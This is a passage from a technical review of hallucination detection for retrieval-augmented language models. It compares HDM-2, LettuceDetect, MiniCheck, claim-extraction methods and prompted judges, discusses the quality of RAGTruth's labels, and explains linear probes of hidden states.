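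The three accounts are consistent if the free model has no class for courtesies but usually doesn't flag them. In an example from the announcement about US transport grants, however, HDM-2 flags a sentence telling readers to visit the Department of Transportation's grants portal, with a score of 0.7734. It doesn't flag a nearly identical sentence in the hospital example, which refers readers to the research office. Each sentence implies that the portal or office exists, so neither is a pure courtesy and the labels are debatable, but treating the two differently is harder to defend.

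Enterprise-specific claims have a similar problem. According to AIMon's documentation, the standard version doesn't flag them, and the model card says the free model can't handle them, yet the free model flags the claim about regional enrolments. AIMon's announcement repeats the example with a slightly shorter prompt and no greetings in the response, and the claim scores 0.793 instead of 0.918. A sentence's score seems to depend partly on the pleasantries around it, unless AIMon changed the model between the two runs.

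### Labelling type and verdict together

A general-purpose language model can read the documents and the answer and return a label that covers both type and verdict. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tried this for Google's benchmark of answers about supplied documents. Two of their prompts tell a judge model to split the response into sentences and give each one of four labels:

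- *supported*: the context entails the sentence;
- *unsupported*: the context does not entail it;
- *contradictory*: the context shows it to be false;
- *no_rad*: the sentence needs no factual attribution, as with opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers.

The judge also gives a reason for each label and, where relevant, an excerpt from the context. In the prompt's example, the context describes apples as red and bananas as yellow. "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported and "Enjoy your fruit!" is *no_rad*.

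The set has no label for common knowledge. Under the stricter of the two prompts, the judge must not use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", so a claim about the boiling point of water counts as unsupported unless the judge treats it as trivial. This suits a benchmark where models are instructed to answer only from the document, but it would produce false alarms for the kettle shop.

However, a joint prompt can include common knowledge. Paudel and colleagues used one to create HDM-2's training data. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 divide its confidence among their three labels for each sentence. HDM-2 therefore learned from labels that a joint system produced, although it checks the context first.

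Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts against human verdicts on about 400 whole responses. They ranked the prompts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for accurate and inaccurate responses. The table compares the stricter four-label prompt with one that asks for a single verdict on the whole response.

| Judge model | Prompt | Inaccurate responses passed | Accurate responses rejected | Macro-F1 |
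|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Single verdict | 95% | 4% | 48.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four labels | 56% | 5% | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Single verdict | 94% | 1% | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o | Four labels | 32% | 17% | 69.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single verdict | 73% | 7% | 61.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Four labels | 34% | 35% | 56.0 |

Labeling each sentence made two of the judges much better at catching bad responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became so strict that it rejected a third of the good ones. It scored highest (70.2) when the prompt asked only for a label of "accurate" or "inaccurate" on each sentence. The other two may have improved because they judged sentence by sentence, quoted evidence or had a label for exempt sentences, but the comparison can't separate these effects.

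Google has since changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly modified the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* still counts a response as accurate if every claim is grounded or does "not require grounding".

The exemption is the risky part of this design because a claim that the judge mistakes for an opinion is never checked. The judge could read "This is the safest kettle on the market" as enthusiasm and exempt it, or treat it as a factual claim and mark it unsupported. GPT-4 was poor at this distinction when Ji and colleagues used it to draft their "no fact" labels.

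*RankJudge* (2026), a system that generates tests for AI judges, lists more exemptions in its prompt. The judge extracts factual claims, marks each as grounded or not, and ignores filler, hedges and remarks about other statements. It also skips negative claims unless the context directly contradicts them, because absence is hard to verify. Under that rule, the judge would skip "The steel body contains no iron" if the product page didn't mention the metal, even though it is common knowledge that steel contains iron.

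### Deciding from the user's request

HaluGate makes its first decision before there is an answer to read. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a small classifier called Sentinel that reads the user's prompt and predicts whether the answer will need fact-checking. "When was Einstein born?" does, but "Write a poem about autumn" does not. There are then three possible paths:

1. If the request isn't factual, the answer goes through unchecked. The classifier adds about 12 milliseconds.
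2. If the request is factual but no tool has returned any data, the answer goes through with a warning that nobody has verified it.
3. If the request is factual and tool results are available, HaluGate compares the answer with them, which brings the total delay to between 76 and 162 milliseconds.

Sentinel classifies 96.4% of its validation examples correctly, but these may be easier than real requests. vLLM took the factual examples from question-answering datasets and the others from collections of stories, code and opinions, so a classifier could do well by recognising the style of a collection. vLLM estimates that about 35% of production requests are non-factual. If Sentinel errs equally often on both kinds, then even at 96.4% accuracy, among 10,000 requests it would label about 234 factual ones as non-factual, and their answers would not be checked.

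vLLM also reports a 72.2% "efficiency gain" from skipping non-factual requests. Skipping 35% of requests can't save more than about 35% of the detection time if requests are similar in length, so the figure must measure something else.

A bigger limitation is that the request doesn't determine what kinds of sentences the answer will contain. "Write a cheerful advert for this kettle" is a creative task, but the advert may still state that customers have 60 days to return the kettle. The answer to a factual question can also be full of courtesies and opinions. A prompt gate saves time, but a separate step still has to sort the sentences in the answers that the gate sends on for checking.

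HaluGate uses a model to mark each token of the answer as supported or hallucinated. HaluGate then joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans, and a second model compares each span with the tool results by natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Entailment cancels the flag, a contradiction gets a severity of 4, and a neutral result gets a severity of 2. HaluGate has no common-knowledge check, so a true fact about boiling water that the tool didn't return would probably get a severity of 2.

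vLLM first tried to have one small model do both jobs, with five labels such as "supported", "contradiction" and "fabrication" for each token. It reached an F1 of only 21.7%, and the developers dropped it. The two-label detector alone had an F1 of 59% on hallucinated tokens, missing nearly half of them, and about a third of its flags were wrong. The NLI model can remove wrong flags, but it can't recover what the detector missed, because it sees only flagged spans.

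The developers conclude that a token classifier can't tell why something is wrong. One failed model is weak evidence for such a general claim, and five labels are harder to get right than two. But the result does suggest that joint labelling doesn't transfer easily to a small model that labels tokens in milliseconds, although large models do it moderately well when they give a reasoned answer for each sentence.

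### Extracting claims and discarding the unverifiable

Any of these designs can begin by splitting the answer into short claims and discarding those that nobody could verify. This removes innocuous statements but doesn't separate the other classes, since someone could verify each of the claims about the return period, the boiling point and the staff discount.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) traces how the filter developed. FActScore (2023) split biographies into single facts and treated all of them as verifiable. SAFE (2024) extended the method to other subjects and added two steps, which rewrote vague references and checked each claim for relevance. *VERISCORE* (2024) found that the relevance check also removed verifiable claims, and that the instructions for the two steps alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims. VeriScore instead uses one prompt to extract only verifiable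 claims, with the neighbouring sentences as context.

The best measurements come from Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. Their own system, Claimify, prompts a language model in three stages:

1. *Selection.* The model drops a sentence with no verifiable content. If only part is verifiable, the model rewrites the sentence to keep that part.
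2. *Disambiguation.* The model looks for words or grammar with more than one reading. If the question and the nearby text don't settle the meaning, it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
3. *Decomposition.* The model splits what is left into claims that make sense on their own, with any inferred context in square brackets.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify and five other methods, running them all on GPT-4o. AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT only classify sentences, while DnD and SAFE split and rewrite them. For the test, three annotators marked which of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72, and 63% of the sentences in the final sample contained a factual claim.

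| Method | Factual sentences dropped | Other sentences kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 6.1% | 11.7% | 91.8% |
| AFaCTA | 5.5% | 40.2% | 81.6% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 3.9% | 43.5% | 81.5% |
| VeriScore | 32.2% | 2.1% | 79.0% |
| SAFE | 0.5% | 93.5% | 65.0% |
| DnD | 0.4% | 97.3% | 63.7% |

For a hallucination detector, the first column of figures matters more, because a factual sentence that the filter drops never gets checked. A polite remark that the filter keeps can cause a false alarm, but a person can dismiss it. VeriScore does badly on this measure. It was meant to stop the loss of verifiable claims, yet it extracted nothing from almost a third of the sentences that had them. SAFE and DnD barely filter at all, and a program that kept everything would be right 63% of the time. SAFE may filter so little because the comparison covers its splitting and rewriting steps but apparently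 not its relevance check.

Claimify's lead is large, but its creators ran the comparison on a single dataset, and one of them was among the annotators. VeriScore's definition of "verifiable" may also be narrower than the annotators' definition.

### Splitting sentences that mix claims

Extraction also helps with sentences that contain several kinds of claim. For example, "Metallica is a musical band that originates from USA" splits into "Metallica is a musical band", which the context check can confirm, and "Metallica originates from the USA", which it can't. Each claim can then have its own type and verdict.

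To measure how much information this process preserves, Metropolitansky and Larson broke sentences into separate pieces. For example, in "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the two numbers are verifiable but "iconic" is not. Claimify's claims covered 87.6% of the verifiable pieces, compared with 56.1% for VeriScore's.

It is less clear how finely to split a sentence. They point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" yields two claims, and that one could go further and extract "California exists". For sorting by type, it makes sense to stop once each claim needs only one source of evidence. Some claims, such as the one about using the 230-volt kettle in the United States, need both the context and common knowledge however finely they are split.

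Splitting can also remove words that a claim needs. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles yields the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might find that Smith opposes regulation in health care, and the claim could then be wrongly refuted. They tested for this by adding all the missing context to each claim and checking whether the evidence and verdict changed. With Google Search as the source of evidence, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had no problem, compared with 78.2% to 78.4% for the other three extraction methods.

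A language model may also correct a mistake while extracting claims from a sentence. If it turns "Lars Ulrich is a guitarist" into "Lars Ulrich is a drummer", the detector passes the corrected claim and misses the error in the original sentence. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore prompts the extractor to copy claims exactly, even implausible or contradictory ones, and not to use outside knowledge. The same prompt limits the extractor to four claims per sentence and ten in total. The GDPR answers that Das and colleagues studied averaged about 18 claims, so this extractor would leave about eight unchecked in a typical answer.

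*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) has the same rule against corrections and adds several for splitting. The extractor separates facts joined by "and" or "or", breaks up lists, and replaces pronouns with names if the response gives them. It also extracts the underlying association from a hedged statement, so "limescale may shorten a kettle's life" becomes a claim linking limescale to a shorter kettle life, whereas the *RankJudge* prompt ignores hedges. But the extractor may do this only if the claim is traceable to documentation, consensus or reputable reports. It therefore has to judge whether evidence exists before anyone has looked for it, and it could drop a made-up hedged claim because the claim has no source.

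*DecMetrics* (2025) applies its verifiability filter after splitting sentences into claims, so it can drop a hypothetical example without losing a fact in the same sentence. HDM-2 skips both steps and passes whole candidate sentences to its common-knowledge check.

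## How is a sentence checked against the supplied documents?

To check a sentence against documents, a detector needs the right passages, a way to compare the sentence with them, and a score for how well they support it. HDM-2 does not retrieve documents and relies on those the user supplies.

### Choosing the passages

A typical RAG system cuts its documents into chunks, often paragraphs. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and ranks the chunks by cosine similarity, *q*·*p* / (‖*q*‖‖*p*‖), where *q* and *p* are the lists for the question and a chunk, treated as vectors. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for Indian consumer law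 this way and gave its model the top four chunks.

The simplest context check uses the same chunks the model received. Suppose the ranking left out the part of the kettle's page about returns. "You can return the kettle within 30 days" is still true, but nothing in the context supports it, so a correct scorer will mark it as unsupported. HDM-2 would then pass it to the common-knowledge check, which can't confirm one shop's policy. Retrieving an outdated page is worse. If an old version of the page allowed 60 days, the check would flag the correct answer of 30 days and accept the wrong answer of 60.

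HalluDetect, the detector Anaokar and colleagues built for their chatbot, fetches twice as many chunks as the chatbot did, so that a true statement is less likely to lack support. On 115 legal conversations, about 54% of its flags were correct, compared with 31% for LettuceDetect, a detector that uses only the text it is given. But HalluDetect also discards flags it rates as minor, and Anaokar and colleagues don't measure the effects of the two changes separately. It still wrongly flagged an email address that the user had typed earlier in the conversation, because the address wasn't in the legal documents. HDM-2 counts the prompt as context, so it should avoid this mistake if the application passes it the chat history.

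The same problem arises with code. For *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which correct answers often call functions defined outside the files in the context. A detector that sees only those files can't tell such a call from a call to an invented function, so the team looked up the missing definitions, including those from outside libraries, and added them to the context.

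A checker can also run a new search for each sentence, but then the sentence has to make sense alone. "It boils at a higher temperature there" is a poor search query because "it" and "there" are undefined. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a small model for checking claims against documents, tested whether rewriting sentences to stand alone improves the check. GPT-4 did the rewriting and changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, but accuracy did not improve. However, those datasets already paired the sentences with documents, and the paper still recommends rewriting when a system has to find the documents first.

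Users can spot retrieval misses more easily if the detector distinguishes sentences the documents contradict from sentences for which they contain no evidence. A missing page usually leads to a "no evidence" result, which is a reason to search again, whereas a contradiction requires a passage that conflicts with the sentence. MiniCheck labels both cases "unsupported", and HDM-2 gives one score for both.

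### Entailment models

An entailment model takes a document and a claim and estimates whether the document supports the claim. MiniCheck computes a score *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*) between 0 and 1 for claim *c* and each document *D*ⱼ, then keeps the highest:

support(*c*) = maxⱼ *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*)

A claim passes if its highest score across the documents exceeds 0.5, so high scores are good here, unlike in HDM-2. Using the maximum makes sense because one supporting document is enough, but it fails when the evidence is split between two documents, unless someone joins them first. Each added document also gives a false claim another chance to pass. If each of 50 irrelevant passages had an independent 1% chance of scoring above 0.5 by mistake, a false claim would pass about 40% of the time.

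Earlier entailment models often overlooked one fact in a sentence that contained several, or failed to combine evidence from different sentences. MiniCheck's training data is designed to address both weaknesses. For each example, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into facts, and GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences for each fact that support it only when combined. For the fact "returning the kettle is free", the pair could be "The shop pays the postage on returned small appliances" and "The kettle counts as a small appliance." GPT-4 then writes one document that contains all the pairs and supports the claim, and another version that leaves out one sentence and usually doesn't support it. A second method removes sentences from real documents.

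The largest of the paper's three models has 770 million parameters and was trained on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 older ones. Its balanced accuracy averaged 74.7% across ten human-labeled datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Running all 13,000 test cases cost $0.24 with this model and $107 with GPT-4.

Splitting sentences into claims before checking them lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points, raised GPT-4's by 0.3, and multiplied the cost by two to four. But without splitting, an entailment model can't show which part of a sentence is wrong, because it outputs only one number for the whole sentence.

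### Token classifiers

A token classifier scores every token of the answer, so it can identify which words are wrong. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) uses a token classifier built on ModernBERT, an encoder language model. Encoders process a whole text at once, so each token's hidden state includes information from the tokens before and after it.

LettuceDetect takes the documents, question and answer as one text of up to 4,096 tokens. In training, each answer token has the label 0 (supported) or 1 (hallucinated). The document and question tokens have no label and add nothing to the training error, but they affect the hidden states of the answer tokens. At test time, the classifier gives each answer token a probability of being hallucinated, and the program joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into spans. The larger version has 396 million parameters. Kovács and Recski report that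 one GPU handles 30 to 60 answers per second.

The newer LettuceDetect-v2-2B, from *Beyond Document Grounding*, is a small generative model fine-tuned (trained further) to list the unsupported parts of the answer, with a category for each. The model has to copy each part exactly, because the program then searches for that text in the answer to find its position. The model accepts up to 32,768 tokens.

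### A wrong number in both kinds of detector

Niu and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth, their collection of labelled RAG answers. A passage about ultrasound recommends 3D scans between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model's answer advises booking a 3D scan "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Both numbers are in the passage, but they give the recommended period for a scan, not the period for the best pictures.

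An entailment model receives the passage and the whole sentence. The passage supports the advice to book between weeks 20 and 32 but not the claim about the best pictures, so the score should be low, say 0.2. A model that relies on matching words might give 0.8, since nearly every word of the sentence is in the passage. If we split the sentence into its two claims first, an entailment model might give 0.95 for the booking advice and 0.1 for the claim about pictures, and we could see which claim is unsupported.

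A token classifier scores the sentence word by word. Suppose it gives "20" and "32" 0.8, "and" 0.6, and every other word less than 0.5. The program joins the three words into one span and correctly flags the answer. But the annotators marked all 58 characters of the phrase from "between" to "pictures", and the detector found 9 of them. The usual measure for spans counts overlapping characters, so the detector's precision is 1, its recall 0.16 and its F1 0.27. Partial matches like this are one reason LettuceDetect-v2-2B has an F1 of 81.8% for whole RAGTruth answers but 57.4% for spans.

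A rule that only checks whether each number appears somewhere in the passage would miss this error. Such a rule can still be useful, because many wrong numbers don't appear in the source at all. *LettucePrevent* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching check on numbers, applied while the model writes, cut numeric hallucinations by more than 60% in every model tested.

### Prompted judges

A general-purpose language model can also do this check with only a prompt. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to find hallucinated spans in RAGTruth. It flagged 97.9% of the answers that human annotators had labeled as containing hallucinations, but only 46.9% of the answers it flagged had that label. Kovács and colleagues found that much newer models also flagged too much in answers about code. For example, Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, often marked correct new lines of code as fabricated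 because they weren't already in the files.

Small judges can instead flag too few answers. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) asked Qwen2.5 3B whether any part of an answer lacked support. It almost never answered yes, and its F1 on RAGTruth was 23.9%. HDM-2 starts from a model of the same family and size, so its much higher score must come mostly from its training on labelled examples.

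Breaking the job into steps helps judges too. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini split each answer into claims and label each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless. For comparison, they gave the same model the whole job in one prompt. On a relabelled part of RAGTruth, the steps raised F1 from 72.7% to 77.6% for judging whole answers and from 8.1% to 40.4% for locating errors. Together with MiniCheck's results, this suggests that splitting an answer helps more with locating errors than with judging the whole answer. The step-by-step version costs about one cent per answer.

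### Long documents

RAGTruth's inputs average 801 tokens and never exceed 2,632, so they fit into every detector discussed here, but a company's contracts may be too long. A detector can cut off the excess, but it then misses any evidence in the part removed. It can also check the document in pieces, as Yu and colleagues do with windows of 25 sentences that overlap by 10.

The judge compares each claim with every window and gives the claim a provisional label. The label is "contradicted" if any window contradicts the claim, "entailed" if at least one window supports it and none contradicts it, and "baseless" if no window does either. The judge then reads the full context and can change the label.

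Their example of why the last step matters is a free-trial policy. One sentence limits a promotional extension to the free-trial plan, another restricts it to new users with a verified identity, and a later one sets its length at seven days. The claim that verified new users can extend the trial once by seven days needs all three. No two-sentence window contains all three, so the claim looks unsupported until the judge reads the whole text.

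In the experiments, reading the full text helped on one dataset, raising recall from 65.5% to 71.8% while slightly lowering precision, and made no overall difference on another. This doesn't fit the explanation in the example, because finding scattered support should cancel false alarms and so raise precision. Here, the second reading mainly caught more hallucinations. Window size had a clearer effect, with F1 at most 77.7% for windows of 15 sentences and at least 83.0% for windows of 25.

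### HDM-2's context module

HDM-2's context module is closest to a token classifier, but it also scores the whole response. Paudel and colleagues built it on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and trained it with low-rank adapters, which change a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. For a weight matrix *W*, training learns two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 2,048 by 2,048, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, where *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, adds only 65,536. A classification layer on top turns the model's hidden states into scores.

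Paudel and colleagues describe the training objective as a combination of a token loss and a sequence loss, a loss being the number that training tries to make small. They give no formula. The usual choice would be cross-entropy, which is large when a confident score is wrong. For a response of *n* tokens with scores *h*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ (1 for hallucinated), and a response score *h*ₛ with label *y*ₛ, it would be:

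*L*ₜ = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *h*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *h*ᵢ)]

*L*ₛ = −[*y*ₛ log *h*ₛ + (1 − *y*ₛ) log(1 − *h*ₛ)]

*L* = *L*ₜ + *λL*ₛ

The weight *λ* sets how much the verdict on the whole response matters compared with identifying which tokens are wrong. In the "Return within 60 days" example, the token scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and only "60" is wrong. If the response score is 0.6, then *L*ₜ is 0.13 and *L*ₛ is 0.51. When *λ* is 1, the response score accounts for 79% of the total loss, so training mostly pushes that score up. When *λ* is 0.1, it accounts for 27%, and the token scores matter more.

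The paper doesn't give the rank of the adapters, the value of *λ*, or the way the model gets one response score from many hidden states. It also doesn't mention any extra weight for hallucinated tokens, which are rare in most answers. Without that weight, a model can keep the token loss low by scoring every token near 0. Anyone reproducing HDM-2 from the paper would have to choose these settings by experiment.

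Qwen-2.5 also differs from an encoder in that each token's hidden state depends only on earlier tokens, and Paudel and colleagues mention no change to this. In the ultrasound answer, the advice to book "between 20 and 32 weeks" becomes wrong only when the words "for the best pictures" follow. A model that works from left to right has no basis for flagging the numbers and can flag only the later words. This shouldn't harm the verdict on the sentence, but it can put the highlight in the wrong place.

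### RAGTruth and HDM-2's scores

RAGTruth contains 17,790 answers. Niu and colleagues collected them by giving 2,965 prompts, covering three tasks, to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B.

- Question answering: 989 everyday questions, each with three web passages.
- Data-to-text writing: 1,033 descriptions of restaurants and bars, based on structured fields and customer reviews from Yelp.
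- Summarisation: 943 news articles.

Two annotators marked the hallucinated words in each answer, and answers on which they differed considerably got a third review. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. Some labels depend on the project's own rules. For example, if a bar's Wi-Fi field is empty and the model writes that the bar has no Wi-Fi, the claim is labeled a hallucination, because an empty field doesn't mean "no".

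More than two years later, *CORTEX* (2026) still describes RAGTruth as the only known public RAG benchmark with human labels detailed enough to test token-level detectors. Most papers on detectors therefore report a score on RAGTruth's test set of 2,700 answers. The table gives F1 for whole answers, in percent.

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
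| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 45.6 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 78.7 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 70.2 | 88.5 | 59.7 | 79.2 |
| LettuceDetect-v2-2B | – | – | – | 81.8 |
| RAG-HAT | 74.8 | 91.6 | 67.6 | 83.9 |
| HDM-2 | 80.6 | 88.5 | 77.7 | 85.0 |

Paudel and colleagues compare HDM-2 only with their own earlier model and with the baselines of Niu and colleagues, which use models from 2023. HDM-2 beats the best of those baselines, a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, by 6.3 points. The comparison omits RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B from 2024 that Kovács and Recski included in their table two months earlier. HDM-2 leads RAG-HAT by 1.1 points overall. Its main advantage is on summaries, where it is ten points ahead, while RAG-HAT is better on data-to-text.

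Differences of one or two points mean little here, because the detectors were trained on different data. LettuceDetect-large was trained on RAGTruth alone, and LettuceDetect-v2-2B on about 145,000 examples covering code and 14 languages. HDM-2 was trained on RAGTruth and on AIMon's own dataset, whose source documents include some from RAGTruth. Paudel and colleagues don't state whether they kept the test documents out of that dataset. If they didn't, HDM-2 was trained on some of the documents it was tested on, though with different answers. Kovács and colleagues warn that their comparison of published RAGTruth scores is not a single leaderboard, and *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) avoids direct comparison with LettuceDetect or MiniCheck for similar reasons.

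Rathmayr and colleagues ran several detectors, though not HDM-2, on the same 2,700 answers. LettuceDetect-large again had an F1 of 79.2%, which rose to 82.0% when they averaged its scores with those of a probe. MiniCheck had an F1 of 57.7%, but this may underrate it, because it was built for single sentences and the team seems to have given it whole answers.

The overall F1 also depends heavily on one task, so the scores for separate tasks are more informative. Across the full collection, 68.6% of the data-to-text answers contain a hallucination, compared with about 30% for the other two tasks. A program that flagged every data-to-text answer and no others would have an F1 of 61%, nearly as high as GPT-4-turbo's score on the test set, without comparing any answer with its source. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that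 accidental features of the dataset may correlate with its labels in this way.

### What the annotators missed

RAGTruth's labels are also incomplete. The company Blue Guardrails had two reviewers relabel 408 of the test answers and released the result in 2025 as RAGTruth++. The number of spans labeled as hallucinated rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues then relabelled nearly the whole test set. A language model first checked every answer, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 (58%) where its labels differed from the original ones. The reviewers found at least one hallucination in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none. The total number of hallucinated answers grew by a factor of 1.68, which would raise their share from 35% to nearly 60%.

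Many of the new spans mark small errors. One source reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another names a plaintiff as Joe Doe, and the model changed it to the more familiar John Doe. About a quarter of the new spans are errors of number or logic, like the first example. The largest group, 39%, is unsupported generalisations, such as calling a country a common route to a destination when the article calls it the easiest. People could disagree about some of those, and the new labels may partly reflect what a language model tends to flag. But RAGTruth++, which came from a separate team, had a similar result.

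The original annotators agreed at a high rate, but two people reading quickly can overlook the same word. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which describes a newer benchmark, found that trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. Model-written labels tend to err the other way, by flagging claims that the documents support. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to label RAGTruth answers from newer models, and in an audit of 90 examples, most of the labeling model's mistakes were false alarms.

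The detectors' scores change under the new labels. On the original test set, LettuceDetect-large had a precision of 80% and a recall of 78%. When Yu and colleagues tested LettuceDetect on their labels, precision was 91% and recall 55%. On RAGTruth++, recall was 23%. Some of its apparent false alarms were evidently correct, but it also missed many of the errors that the original annotators had missed. We would expect this of a detector trained on the original labels, because training treats every unmarked error as correct text. HDM-2 was trained partly on the same labels, so its score of 85.0% measures agreement with annotators who overlooked many small errors. Its recall on the corrected labels could be much lower.

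The judges may also over-flag less than their reputation suggests. Fewer than half of GPT-4-turbo's flags matched the original labels, but a single prompt to GPT-4o mini had a precision of 86% on RAGTruth++. This is only weak evidence, because the models and the sets of answers differ. On code, where Kovács and colleagues reviewed every test example, the judges did over-flag.

### Why summaries are hardest

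Every detector in the table with separate scores does worse on summaries than on data-to-text, and all but GPT-4-turbo do worse on summaries than on questions. The gap remains with the corrected labels. Yu and colleagues' system has an F1 of 74.0% on summaries, 80.6% on questions and 92.7% on data-to-text.

Part of the gap between summaries and data-to-text arises because F1 rises with the share of hallucinated answers. That can't explain the gap between summaries and question answering, since hallucinations are about as common in both. Rathmayr and colleagues also measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on that share, and hallucinations were still hardest to detect in summaries for all four models whose hidden states they probed.

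Length may help explain why hallucinations are harder to detect in summaries. The older news articles in RAGTruth average 648 words, while the passages for questions average 243, and models hallucinate more when they summarise longer articles. Rathmayr and colleagues tested whether length alone could separate good answers from bad ones. It did so moderately well for questions, with an AUROC of 0.71, so detectors can easily use it as a clue there. For summaries the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. But length was just as uninformative for data-to-text, where detection is not hard, so the lack of this clue can't fully explain the difficulty with summaries. The test also doesn't show whether evidence is harder to find in a long article.

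On summaries, detectors fail mostly by missing errors. HDM-2's precision is 88.7%, as good as on data-to-text, but its recall is 69.1%, compared with 88.8% on data-to-text. LettuceDetect-large catches only 55.9% of the bad summaries. In data-to-text, many errors conflict with a single field, such as the one for Wi-Fi, and a detector can compare the two directly. A summary combines and rewords sentences from all over an article, so an error may be a slightly stronger verb or a detail attached to the wrong person, with no single sentence to compare it with. Niu and colleagues found that detectors catch fewer subtle hallucinations than evident ones, which fits this explanation, although they did not test it for summaries separately.

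## How does a probe of a frozen model test a claim against common knowledge?

The kettle's product page has nothing about boiling points, so both of the assistant's sentences about water fail HDM-2's context check. Only the sentence about mountains is false. To separate the two, HDM-2 uses a probe, which estimates from a language model's hidden states whether a sentence agrees with what the model learned in training. The method has three steps:

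1. Feed the sentence to a language model whose weights stay fixed. The model writes nothing and only computes hidden states for the tokens.
2. Take the hidden state of one token at one chosen layer. Many probes use the last token, because its hidden state can draw on the whole sentence.
3. Apply a small trained classifier that turns this list of numbers into a score.

The simplest classifier is linear:

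score = *σ*(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a single number. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each entry of *h* by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function *σ* then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A hidden state in Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct has 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe for it learns 2,049 numbers. For an example with only three numbers, which we can work by hand, let *w* be (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and *b* be −1, and let high scores mean "false".

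| Sentence | *h* | *w*·*h* + *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On a high mountain water boils at a higher temperature." | (1, −2, 3) | 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
| "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." | (1, 2, 1) | 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the sentence about mountains and passes the other one.

Training finds *w* and *b* from labelled sentences. For a sentence with label *y* (1 for false, 0 for true) and probe score *p*, each training step changes *w* by −*η*(*p* − *y*)*h* and *b* by −*η*(*p* − *y*), where *η* is a small step size. For the mountain sentence, *p* − *y* is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12. With *η* at 0.1, one step changes *w* to about (0.512, −0.524, 0.536) and raises the score from 0.88 to 0.90.

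Paudel and colleagues froze the language model during these steps so that the classifier would use the model's knowledge from pre-training. A few thousand labelled sentences are too few to teach a model where every city is, but they can teach a classifier how the model's hidden states differ between true and false sentences, if there is a consistent difference. If training could also change the model, training might fit it to the quirks of those sentences and damage the knowledge the probe is supposed to read.

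Freezing the model also saves computation, because a researcher can compute the hidden states once, store them and fit many classifiers to them. But HDM-2's context module alters the model through its adapters, so the common-knowledge check presumably needs a separate pass with the adapters switched off.

### SAPLMA and the True-False dataset

HDM-2's probe follows a method called SAPLMA. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested it in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* on two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They reasoned that a model has to keep track of truth to predict text well. For example, the sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to call this an old misconception, while the sentence after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be about other planets.

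A model might write a sentence even if it can represent that sentence as false because, as Azaria and Mitchell point out, it commits to one token at a time. After writing "Pluto is the smallest", it has few correct ways to finish the sentence. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, since Pluto is the second largest. A probe reads the sentence after it is complete, when the mistake may be easier to detect.

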